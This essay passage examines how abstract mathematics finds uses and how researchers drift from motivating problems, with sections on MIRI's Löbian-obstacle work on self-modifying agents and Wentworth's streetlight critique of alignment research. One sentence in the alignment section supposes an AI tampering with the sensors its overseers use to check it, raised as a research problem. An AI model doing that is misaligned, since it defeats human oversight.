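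Mordell's own conjecture of 1922 was an even better test. The equation x² + y² = 1 has infinitely many rational solutions, such as (3/5, 4/5), but Mordell conjectured that every curve of genus 2 or more has only finitely many. The genus measures a curve's complexity and is roughly the number of holes in the surface formed by the curve's complex-number solutions. The curve x⁴ + y⁴ = 1, for example, has genus 3.

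Progress came through an analogy, promoted in Lang's book, that replaces numbers with functions. Yuri Manin proved the analogous statement for functions in 1963, though others later repaired a gap in his proof, and Hans Grauert found another proof in 1965. Nobody could adapt either proof to ordinary numbers. In 1968 Alexey Parshin showed that Mordell's conjecture would follow from one by Shafarevich. As late as 1979 André Weil, one of the creators of modern algebraic geometry, saw no serious reason to bet for or against Mordell's conjecture. Gerd Faltings proved Shafarevich's conjecture, and therefore Mordell's, in 1983. Lang stresses that Faltings relied on the full abstract machinery.

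Siegel's prediction was therefore badly wrong. He had made a similar mistake around 1960, when he advised against founding an institute for Friedrich Hirzebruch because he thought Hirzebruch's abstract field would probably exhaust itself within a few years. Hirzebruch's work instead became part of the background to later arithmetic, including a second proof of Mordell's conjecture by Paul Vojta. Enrico Bombieri then simplified Vojta's proof by removing its newest machinery, although he still needed a classical theorem about surfaces. Some of the abstraction had apparently helped people find the argument without being essential to it, so Mordell had some reason to prefer simpler methods. Lang admitted that much of the groundwork was dry and that he could not read a good deal of Grothendieck.

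This history supports Borel's view that an abstract theory can prove useful on old problems. It also counts against the idea that an abstract field soon needs fresh empirical material, though von Neumann had exempted subjects led by people of exceptional taste. But the successes were all within mathematics. Mazur (2005), in *For Serge*, describes Lang's lifelong vision as the idea that the geometry of an equation largely determines its rational solutions. Mathematicians used the abstract methods toward that aim and could always compare them with equations they already cared about.

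### Replies to the success stories

People choose success stories after they know the outcome, and they rarely write about theorems that have found no use. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematicians produced 2,000 abstract theories in a century and that 1 per cent found an important application. That would give twenty cases, more than enough for an essay like Flexner's, and the essay would look much the same if the rate were 50 per cent. The four cases show that abstract mathematics can become useful long after it is developed, but not how often this happens.

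Richard Hamming argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* (1980) that scientists also select mathematics to fit the situation. When single numbers did not describe forces well, people invented vectors, and later tensors. A good fit is less surprising if people looked for it and discarded what did not work.

The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness answered Wigner more directly in *Solving Wigner's Mystery* (2008). He argued that much mathematics arose from the sciences, and that people build new theories by analogy with old ones that already worked, then add the complications the old ones left out. Riemann's geometry fits this account well. It extended the theory of curved surfaces that Carl Friedrich Gauss developed while surveying Hanover, and Riemann ended his lecture by asking what determines the geometry of physical space, a question Einstein's theory came close to answering.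 Euler's theorem fits much less well because it grew out of curiosity about whole numbers. RSA therefore remains a counterexample to any claim that useful mathematics has to stay near an empirical source.

Even so, the example of RSA does little to defend a field that started from an outside problem and left it. Neither Euler nor Minkowski had such a problem to neglect, so cryptographers later benefited from their work without anyone having been left waiting for help. The clinic's manager was waiting for help, and a use for the queueing theorems elsewhere would not provide it.

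### Citation steps between research and patents

A less selective approach is to count connections across the whole literature. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this in 2017 with 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They counted an article cited by a patent as one step from a patent, an article cited by that article but by no patent as two steps, and so on. These chains of citations resemble the paths to practice in Papadimitriou's graph.

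Of the articles that were cited at least once, 80 per cent could be linked through citations to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents could be linked back to an article. These chains were typically two to four citations long, but the length varied by field, and mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents. Articles and patents that were directly linked tended to have more impact within their own domains.

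These figures make it hard to argue that most research is unconnected to invention, but a citation is weak evidence of use. If ten later articles cite each article, a chain of three citations can link one article to a thousand others, and a patent needs to cite only one of those for the first article to count as connected. Some of the citations will be courtesies. The count also misses some of the most useful mathematics, because engineers seldom cite a source for calculus or Euler's theorem, and it does not show whether an article helped with the problem that prompted it.

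### The chance of a use before a deadline

Hardy defined useful knowledge as knowledge likely to add to people's material comfort "now or in the comparatively near future". That time limit matters when the motivating problem has a deadline. Suppose every result is eventually used, an unused result has the same chance of being used each year, and half of all results have been used after m years. The chance that a result is used within T years is then 1 − 2^(−T/m). If the median wait is 50 years, which is within the range of thirty to a hundred years that von Neumann gave in 1954, the chance of use within ten years is 1 − 2^(−0.2), or about 13 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the median.

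| Median wait | Used within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 16% | 29% | 58% |
| 50 years | 7% | 13% | 29% |
| 100 years | 3% | 7% | 16% |

The assumption that every result finds a use is optimistic. If only half ever do, and the median wait among those is still 50 years, a new result has about a 6.5 per cent chance of finding a use within ten years. A result that has already gone 50 years without a use has about a 4.3 per cent chance of finding one in the next ten, because two-thirds of the results still unused by then will never be useful. A long period without a use is therefore some evidence against a theory, but not very strong evidence, and Siegel could have learned almost nothing from only a few years.

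A good defence of abstract work is that a field produces many results and needs only one to succeed. Under the original assumptions, twenty independent results have a 94 per cent chance of at least one use, in any area, within ten years. But if only one use in ten concerns the problem the field began with, the chance that any of the twenty helps with that problem by the deadline is about 24 per cent. Related results also tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower both figures.

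## Why solvable puzzles displace the original question

Whether a theory helps before a deadline also depends on which questions its researchers choose. When researchers abandon the motivating problem, they usually do so unintentionally. They care about it, but while working on it they take up a neater question for good reasons and never return. Journals and employers encourage this by rewarding results, but solvable puzzles would attract researchers even without those rewards.

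### Nerd-sniping, streetlights and the XY problem

Nerd-sniping means capturing a technically minded person's attention with an absorbing puzzle, whatever its importance. The phrase comes from *Nerd Sniping* (2007), a strip in Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd. A man beside a road holds up a sign to a physicist who is crossing. It shows an infinite grid of one-ohm resistors and asks for the resistance between two points a knight's move apart. The physicist stops to think, and a truck hits him.

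According to Explain xkcd's *Nerd Sniping*, a reader-written commentary, the answer to the resistor puzzle is 4/π − 1/2, or about 0.773 ohms. Munroe had found the puzzle in a mock aptitude test from Google. He and a professor filled a blackboard without making progress, and he was irritated to learn later that it was a research problem. In the comments below the commentary, readers argued about the resistors from the first post on.

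The mathematician John Conway told a similar story about himself. He was walking through Cambridge after a lecture by Donald Coxeter, who had asked for a unified proof of something he could show only in selected cases. Conway stopped in the middle of a road when he saw the solution, and a large truck hit him. He limped back to tell Coxeter, and the two published it together. His absorption helped mathematics because Coxeter wanted that problem solved, and nerd-sniping harms research only when it distracts someone from something more important.

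The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Similarly, a researcher may pick a question, even a dull one, simply because existing methods can answer it. Noam Chomsky used the joke to describe science in general, which he thought had no other choice. He had a point, since a search in complete darkness may find nothing. Whether it is foolish to search under the light depends on how likely the keys are to be there and how likely the man would be to find them in the park.

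In technical support, the XY problem occurs when someone wants to do Y, believes that X is the way to do it, and asks only about X. For example, a user who needs to know a file's type asks how to extract the last three characters of its name. Even with a correct answer, the user's program will fail on a file that ends in "jpeg". A good helper asks what the characters are for. Researchers have this conversation less often, because the person who turned a practical need into a mathematical question may also be the one answering it, or may have left the field years ago.

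### From a safe machine to Löb's theorem

Researchers in and around MIRI followed a chain of questions in which each step was reasonable. The motivating problem is whether an AI system will stay safe if it can rewrite its own program, which it might do many times.

Rewriting oneself is much like building a new agent and handing over to it, which raises the question of when an agent may trust its successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. It says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

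In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff narrowed the question to agents that act on proofs, and asked what such an agent can prove about its own proof system. They had good reason to focus on proofs, because small risks add up. If each of a thousand modifications carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. Yudkowsky granted that a realistic AI would work very differently, but he compared the problem to chess, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited power.

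The answer to their question depends on a theorem that logicians had proved for other reasons. Kurt Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Leon Henkin put a related question in 1952, which was whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb's answer, in 1955, was a general theorem. Let T be a formal system that includes the standard axioms of arithmetic, and write □P for "P is provable in T". Löb's theorem states that

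if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that T can prove this formula only for sentences P that it already proves. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so T trivially proves the formula for it and, by Löb's theorem, proves the sentence too. If P is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove that it does not prove 0 = 1.

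The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any P, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P, so S amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Suppose S has a proof. Then □S → P has a proof too, and so does □S, because whenever a sentence has a proof in T, T proves that it does. Together they give a proof of P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □S → □P. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then T proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S, so S has a proof. By the first part of the argument, P has one as well.

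### The obstacle and what each step leaves out

Suppose an agent takes an action only when T proves it safe, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The successor may be cleverer, so the agent cannot predict everything it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore wanted trust to rest on general reasoning about the successor, a requirement they called the Vingean principle. The natural argument is that the successor will do b only if T proves b safe, so b is safe. The last step requires □P → P (if T proves P, then P is true), with "b is safe" as P, and T proves that only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

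An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system of axioms. In a chain of systems from T₀ to T₁₀, T₀ is ordinary arithmetic and each later system adds axioms stating that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, and so on down to T₀. The tenth successor has none of the added axioms, though the designers presumably wanted each successor to be more capable than the last.

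| New question | What the move to it leaves out |
|---|---|
| When may an agent trust its successor? | Whether the first agent was safe, and any harm it does without changing itself |
| What can a proof-based agent prove about its own proof system? | Agents that learn from data and weigh probabilities |
| For which sentences does T prove □P → P? | Agents, actions and safety |

The second omission mattered. Also in 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which means that much of the obstacle came from the decision to study agents that rely on proofs. Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors, which Demski and colleagues set out to show twelve years later.

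Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy, which specifies what to do after every possible observation. For each policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. They found this unsatisfying because an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

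An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic but can fail to cooperate with itself. In one example from Demski and colleagues, the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and presses again. It receives $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red, even though green twice pays more. The researchers therefore had to assume that such failures do not occur. Their most careful theorem also requires the agent to know how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is, which they compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

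They say that tiling theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice. Still, they start from safety and restore some of what the earlier steps had dropped. They think the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI may be even more important than whether an AI can trust its successor.

Others have kept working on the version with proofs. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) found that basic tiling seems to work if the agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor noted that someone had suggested this thirteen years earlier. This approach neatly avoids the difficulty, but it leaves open whether a future AI would rely on proofs at all.

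### How small losses add up

Suppose each move to a new question has a 0.8 probability of keeping the work relevant to the motivating problem, independently of the other moves. After three moves, as in the chain that ends at Löb's theorem, the probability that the work is still relevant is about 0.51. After five, it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. To keep it above one half after five moves, the probability for each move would have to be above about 0.87.

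The numbers are invented, but they show why careful people may not notice drift. A researcher or referee usually compares a new question only with the one just before it, so every move looks worthwhile. People see the loss only if they compare the fifth question with the first, and a student who joins the field at the fourth may never have thought much about the first.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. Someone who returns to the original question after each step can correct a bad move, so the losses need not keep multiplying. But if a field only continues from its latest theorem, careful work later cannot make up for an early mistake.

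### A choice between two problems

Researchers also drift from the motivating problem when they choose between problems available at the same time. Let relevance be the probability that a solution would help with the motivating problem. Suppose problem A has relevance 0.5, but an attempt has only a 0.05 chance of solving it, while problem B has relevance 0.02 and a 0.8 chance of being solved. If a helpful solution counts as 1, the expected value of an attempt is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for A and 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 for B.

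| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected solutions from 100 attempts | 5 | 80 |
| Expected solutions that help | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Chance of no solution in ten attempts | 60% | about 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a researcher can work on either of two problems, A or B. A is the better choice for advancing the motivating problem, but B yields sixteen times as many results. After ten attempts, a researcher who sticks with A will probably have no results, while one who chooses B will almost certainly have several theorems and a feeling of progress. The researcher also finds out fairly soon whether a problem is solved, but may not learn for decades whether solving it helps with the original question.

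A small change in the chance of success can reverse this comparison, though. If the chance of solving A were 3 per cent instead of 5, its expected value would fall to 0.015 and B would be slightly better. Hardly anyone can estimate the chance of solving an open problem that closely, so a person who prefers B can defend the choice in good faith and may be right.

### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth (2024), who works on alignment theory, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers work where progress is easy rather than where the solution is likely to be. He offered two explanations, the first of which could be true even if no one had made a mistake.

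In Wentworth's "selection" model, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a research problem. Alice takes up eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the report. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no headway, and moves to AI governance. Bob takes up debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth conceded that the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones under this model.

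The two invented problems show how quickly selection could work. Suppose 100 people start on A and 100 on B, and after each round everyone without a solution leaves. After one round, an average of 5 people remain on A and 80 on B. After two rounds, the averages are 0.25 and 64. A visitor would then find many people working on B and almost none on A, and might conclude that everyone had judged B more important.

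Wentworth's second explanation is that individuals flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, is also studying how to elicit an AI's knowledge when she notices that the AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start, and she turns back to something easier. She justifies the switch only afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part. Most often, Wentworth thought, she does not consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

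The selection model is more convincing, since it follows from ordinary facts about funding and morale. The flinching model is hard to test. Wentworth wrote that a person who flinches can always find another rationalization, so no answer from Carol could count against the model. Some of her answers could also be true. The square-root staffing rule for hospitals, for example, came from a simplified model and does help with the original problem. Drawing only on personal experience, one commenter doubted that people flinch in this way, because alignment researchers win respect for pointing out new difficulties, and another replied that five years earlier people had openly admitted that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat.

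Wentworth assumed that most of the field was searching in the wrong place, and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments. He blamed recruitment through university clubs of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He wanted more people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, because they know enough applied mathematics to notice when a problem resembles one they can already solve. A commenter familiar with MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20 per cent of its recent participants had been undergraduates. Broad knowledge may well give researchers more ways to approach a hard problem, but it also leaves them with more puzzles to be distracted by, as happened to the physicist in Munroe's comic.

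### Replies to the streetlight charge

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, agreed that much of the work was streetlighting but thought Wentworth was wrong to dismiss the whole field. Gao drew a comparison with early language models. Specialists in language and vision used to insist that neural networks learned only the surface of language, so building larger ones was no progress towards real understanding. Larger networks proved them wrong, so work that appears to avoid the central problem can be the way to solve it.

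Wentworth partly accepted this, but he complained that the worst work was also the most popular. He proposed testing whether research is general enough to stay relevant after other parts of the problem have been solved and circumstances have changed. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in language modelling too, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. Both agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might be on the right track, though Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field seemed to have.

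Gao's example is a good warning against judging a method by its appearance, but it is one success, recognized in hindsight. Language model developers also had an external check throughout, because they could measure whether a larger model performed better. Alignment researchers can test current systems in many ways, but they have no equally direct measure of whether a method will work on a much more capable one.

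Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organize ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as an exception to the general failure, but objected to the blanket dismissal. Gietelink Oldenziel called research on debate vitally important and argued that antagonizing other researchers would make it harder to win support for theory. Gietelink Oldenziel thought mathematical work might be crucial but might also come too late or fail to deliver, and that if it succeeded, it would do so by engaging with ordinary, practical work. Gietelink Oldenziel also shared Adam Shai's remark that turning an idea into an experiment or a concrete model is one of the main ways to find out whether the idea is wrong, as well as a way to persuade other people.

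Some critics turned the charge against agent foundations. One called the field a castle in the clouds and said alignment research became grounded only when people began to experiment with real machine-learning models. A defender answered that taking a model to infinity is a standard tool throughout mathematics and engineering, and that agent-foundations researchers were the ones trying to remove the artificial boundary between an agent and its environment. Another critic thought persisting with a doomed approach had probably done as much damage as streetlighting. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist who considers the aims of agent foundations essential, nonetheless faulted MIRI for engaging too little with earlier research.

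The countercharge is fair, because a problem can be mathematically hard and still be chosen because the tools for it already exist. Logicians had been developing tools for questions about provability since Gödel, so a researcher who reached the Löbian obstacle had well-defined questions to work on, while nobody knew how to begin on the safety of a learned system. Work on the obstacle does rather badly on Wentworth's own test of generality, since the obstacle did not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. The question of when one agent should trust another still applies to such agents, and Demski and colleagues were still working on it in 2025.

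## How publication rewards technical display over relevance

A researcher who solves a puzzle still has to persuade other people that the solution matters. Journal referees, hiring committees and funders rarely have time to check whether a theorem helps with an outside problem, so they judge it largely by what is on the page.

### Why difficulty earns the credit

Suppose a journal receives a paper about the clinic with infinitely many doctors. A referee who knows queueing theory can see within minutes that the proof is hard. Checking it may take days, but the paper contains everything the referee needs, and a second referee should reach the same verdict. To judge whether the theorem would help a real clinic, the referee would need records of arrivals and waits, and perhaps a manager willing to try a new rota. Referees seldom have either, so they guess, and may well disagree.

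A referee who cares equally about difficulty and relevance will still reward mostly difficulty if relevance is harder to judge. Suppose both vary by the same amount from paper to paper, and the referee judges difficulty exactly but relevance with random errors whose variance is four times that of relevance itself. A sensible referee will allow for these errors with the standard statistical rule, which multiplies the estimated relevance's distance from the average by 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. An author who makes a paper one point harder therefore gains a full point, while one who makes it one point more relevant gains 0.2 points on average. If both improvements take the same work, an author who needs to publish will choose difficulty, even if nobody is vain or careless. If better evidence, such as a trial in a real clinic, cut the error variance to a quarter of the variance of relevance, the multiplier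 would rise to 0.8 and the advantage of difficulty would shrink.

The numbers are invented, and real referees may judge papers quite differently. But if the mechanism works at all, it can sustain itself, because the authors who publish most become the next referees and teachers.

### What economics students thought would help them

Students seem to learn early what their field rewards. In *The Making of an Economist* (1987), David Colander and Arjo Klamer surveyed 212 graduate students at six leading American economics departments and asked what would put a student on the fast track. Sixty-five per cent said that being good at solving problems was very important, and 57 per cent said the same of excellence in mathematics. Only 3 per cent said so of a thorough knowledge of the economy, which 68 per cent called unimportant.

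The survey measured what students believed, and they may have been wrong about what hiring committees wanted. It also does not show that mathematics kept anyone from learning about the economy. Still, students have little reason to spend time learning about the economy if they believe that this knowledge will not help them.

When Colander repeated the survey about fifteen years later, the share who called excellence in mathematics very important had fallen to 30 per cent. The share who said this of empirical research had risen from 16 to 30 per cent, and 51 per cent now called knowledge of the economy unimportant. The fall for mathematics is hard to interpret because, as Colander wrote in a later book quoted by Econlib, students had by then "been prescreened to be comfortable with the mathematics". They knew what graduate school involved, and departments selected people who suited it. Students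 may be less likely to think a skill decides who succeeds when all their classmates have it. Prescreening would not explain the rise for empirical research, which looks more like a real change in what the field valued. Colander also thought economics changes slowly, as new economists replace those who retire, and he put the turnover between the two surveys at about 30 per cent. At that rate, one generation's standards could influence refereeing for decades.

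### Mathiness in economics and machine learning

Mathiness is mathematics that impresses readers without supporting or clarifying a paper's claims. The economist Paul Romer coined the word in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He thought that good theory ties its words tightly to its symbols, and its symbols to things people can observe, whereas mathiness leaves those links loose. One of his examples was a paper by Michele Boldrin and David Levine on "perfectly competitive innovation". Perfect competition normally means that there are so many sellers that each has to accept the going price. Romer objected that the innovator in this model starts as the only seller of a new good and still accepts the price as given. The theorems may be valid, but a reader who takes the title in its usual sense will misunderstand what they are about.

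Romer had a stake in the dispute, because his own theory of growth gives innovators some monopoly power and the economists he criticized preferred models without it. But his argument about incentives does not depend on who was right about growth. He compared mathematical theory to the used-car market, where buyers cannot easily tell a good car from a bad one. Readers who have wasted time on too much mathiness will stop taking any paper with symbols seriously, and authors will then stop doing the hard work that real theory requires.

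Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a similar complaint about machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They wrote that authors insert theorems to lend authority to experimental results, even when the theorems do not support the main claims. Their examples included one of Steinhardt's own papers and the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. The Adam paper offered a proof that the method converges on convex problems, which are shaped like a single valley, but the paper was mainly about neural networks, and training them is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong.

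The mistake did little harm to people who used Adam, because they could see that it trained their networks well without relying on the theorem. The example also casts some doubt on the claim that referees can check correctness easily, since the error went uncorrected for several years in a widely read paper. Referees can see at a glance that a proof looks difficult, but checking each step takes much longer.

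*From Zero to Hero* (2023), a spoof of machine-learning research, presents a system for complicating the equations in unsuccessful papers and claims that leading conferences accept work solely for the complexity of its mathematics. One of its supposed failures is Kaiming He's paper on residual networks, which is actually among the most cited in the field despite its simple equations. The joke works because the suspicion is familiar, but He's paper suggests that simple work can succeed if the method works.

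### A meaningless equation in an abstract

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by mathematics. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this suspicion on 200 American adults who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. He recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

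Each participant read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. They rated the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100. Eriksson had chosen one abstract at random and added a sentence containing an equation, presented as a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything that the equation's symbols could stand for.

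On average, participants rated whichever abstract included the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. The table shows this advantage by area of degree. The intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, show roughly which true effects are compatible with the data.

| Area of degree | People | Average advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
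| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson writes in his abstract that he did not find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. For medicine this is accurate but easy to misread, because with only 16 people in that group, the experiment could not distinguish between no effect and one larger than the humanities group showed. The result for mathematics, science and technology is much more informative, because its interval excludes an advantage of 6.6 points.

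The effect was at least as strong among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson thought training in mathematics probably made the difference, but he acknowledged that he had not tested this and that the groups may differ in other ways. He also suggested that people may be impressed by anything they do not understand. In an earlier experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Eriksson did not try adding a meaningless sentence without an equation, so his experiment cannot show whether the effect is specific to mathematics.

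The participants also differed greatly from journal referees. Only 12 per cent had a doctorate, they read abstracts instead of papers, and few are likely to have specialized in the topics. The experiment is good evidence that an equation can impress some educated readers, but weaker evidence about what journals accept.

### Equations and citations

In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) studied all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. They compared the number of equations per page, counting only those set on separate lines, with the citations each paper had received by May 2011, excluding self-citations and adjusting for each paper's length and journal. They classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract used "model" or a related word in a suitable sense, a rough rule that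 was right for 84.5 per cent of a sample they checked.

Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28 per cent fewer citations overall and 35 per cent fewer from non-theoretical papers. Equations in an appendix made no detectable difference. Across papers of all lengths, equation density had no clear effect on citations from theoretical papers. Among longer papers, theoretical citations increased with equation density when the analysis combined equations from the text and appendices, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance for the main text alone (P = 0.074).

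The pattern might still help to measure whether a field is turning inward. Take an imaginary paper with 100 citations, 22 of them from theoretical papers, close to the proportion Fawcett and Higginson found. If each of two additional equations per page cuts the non-theoretical citations by 35 per cent, they fall from 78 to about 33. The theoretical citations fall only to about 20, because their estimated reduction was 4 per cent per equation, indistinguishable from zero. The theoretical share therefore rises from 22 to 38 per cent, even though theorists cite the paper no more than before. In Papadimitriou's picture of a science as a graph, the paper has lost many of its links to non-theoretical work while keeping most of its links to other theory.

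But a single year's papers cannot show that a field is turning inward. That would require tracking the share over many years and checking that it rose for similar kinds of paper. Even then, outsiders might have stopped citing the theory because it had become too hard to read, it no longer helped them, or they already knew its results.

Biologists raised a version of this objection at once. In *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, Gibbons (2012) argued that biologists may simply find theory less interesting than data, perhaps rationally, since most proposed theories are likely to be wrong. Citation counts cannot distinguish a dislike of equations from a lack of interest in their subject. Gibbons also repeated the analysis while letting the effect differ between journals. The new model fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. In *The American Naturalist*,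 which publishes more theory, each additional equation per page was associated with about 2.1 times as many citations. If that estimate is right, whether equations attract or deter readers can depend on the journal. Fawcett and Higginson partly answered the point about interest in theory by leaving out every paper without an equation, which removed the purely empirical work. The remaining 247 papers showed the same decline.

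Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, objected that a correlation does not show what caused the low citation counts, and that citations do not measure understanding. The paper that introduced BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had some 32,000 citations at the time, yet biologists routinely misread the tool's scores. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed readers. They had once expressed a model of malaria immunity entirely in analogies, and because they never managed to turn it into mathematics, it was nearly useless for further work.

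The two sides also disagreed about where equations belong. Fawcett and Higginson recommended more explanatory text between equations, so that biologists could judge whether the assumptions suit their own organisms, and suggested moving some of the mathematics to an appendix. Chitnis and Smith feared that authors would explain equations in an appendix less carefully and that reviewers would be less likely to check them. Both concerns are reasonable, since outsiders cannot see the assumptions behind an unexplained equation, and referees may also miss them if the equation is in an appendix.

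If poor mathematical training explained the pattern, it ought to disappear in physics. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, examined the first 1,000 articles from each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*, from 2005 and 2010. Citations declined slightly as equations became denser, but they dismissed the decline because it was small compared with the variation between papers. This was a mistake, because with enough papers there can be a real difference between averages even when individual papers vary widely. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, fitted a statistical model to the same data and found 6 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page, or 8 per cent among papers with fewer than 100 citations.

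Kollmer was not persuaded. He told Physics World (*Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?*, 2016) that correlations cannot reveal the cause, and that theoretical and experimental areas differ in how many people work in them. A theoretical topic with 100 active researchers will usually collect fewer citations than an experimental one with 1,000, even if everybody reads every equation. This difference in size may be enough to explain an effect of 6 per cent. The much larger effect in biology is harder to dismiss, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to physicists' better training.

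### Which readers reward formalism

These results do not show that formalism is generally rewarded. Eriksson's readers with mathematical or scientific training gave no extra credit for a meaningless equation, and most biologists seem to cite papers with more equations less often. Some biologists have to defend theory against their referees. *Are theoretical results 'Results'?* (2018) answers reviewers who wanted conclusions drawn directly from data, and shows how a few lines of algebra can reveal a physical law in a set of measurements. Others think caution about equations is justified. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* argues that exact numerical equations are seldom true of living things, and that many formulas in theoretical biology are probably only approximate.

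The evidence is consistent with the reward for technical display depending on the reader. Mathematics may impress people who respect it but cannot follow it, while people who want data may lose interest. These studies provide the least evidence about specialists, who can follow the mathematics and decide most of what a mathematical field publishes. Eriksson tested whether readers would notice nonsense, but a field that drifts from its motivating problem usually produces sound theorems. An expert who immediately spots a meaningless equation may still admire a difficult, valid theorem that helps nobody.

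A mathematical journal could test whether referees reward technical display by sending them two versions of the same paper, one with an added theorem that is correct and difficult but irrelevant to the paper's stated problem. If the longer version got better scores, the reward for display would extend to experts. If it did not, the students in Colander and Klamer's survey may have been right about the importance of mathematics simply because it helped them solve problems.

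A field can suffer even if formalism puts readers off. *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology* argues that poor communication between theorists and empirical researchers may contribute to wasted research. Ecologists who skip the equations cannot tell theorists that an assumption is wrong for their species, so theorists hear mainly from each other. The paper's relevance then goes unchecked, as it also does when a referee overrates the paper.

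### When theorems become cheap

AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, and they are making papers of every kind much easier to write. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that it received 40,363 in September 2026, and that those submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions took eight years to double and then nearly doubled again in two. The totals cover many subjects besides mathematics, and submissions to the artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

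On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris called this a stopgap, saying that before AI there had been a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers. According to Gault (2026), arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", of authors who split one study into several papers, and of a marked increase in dense AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time.

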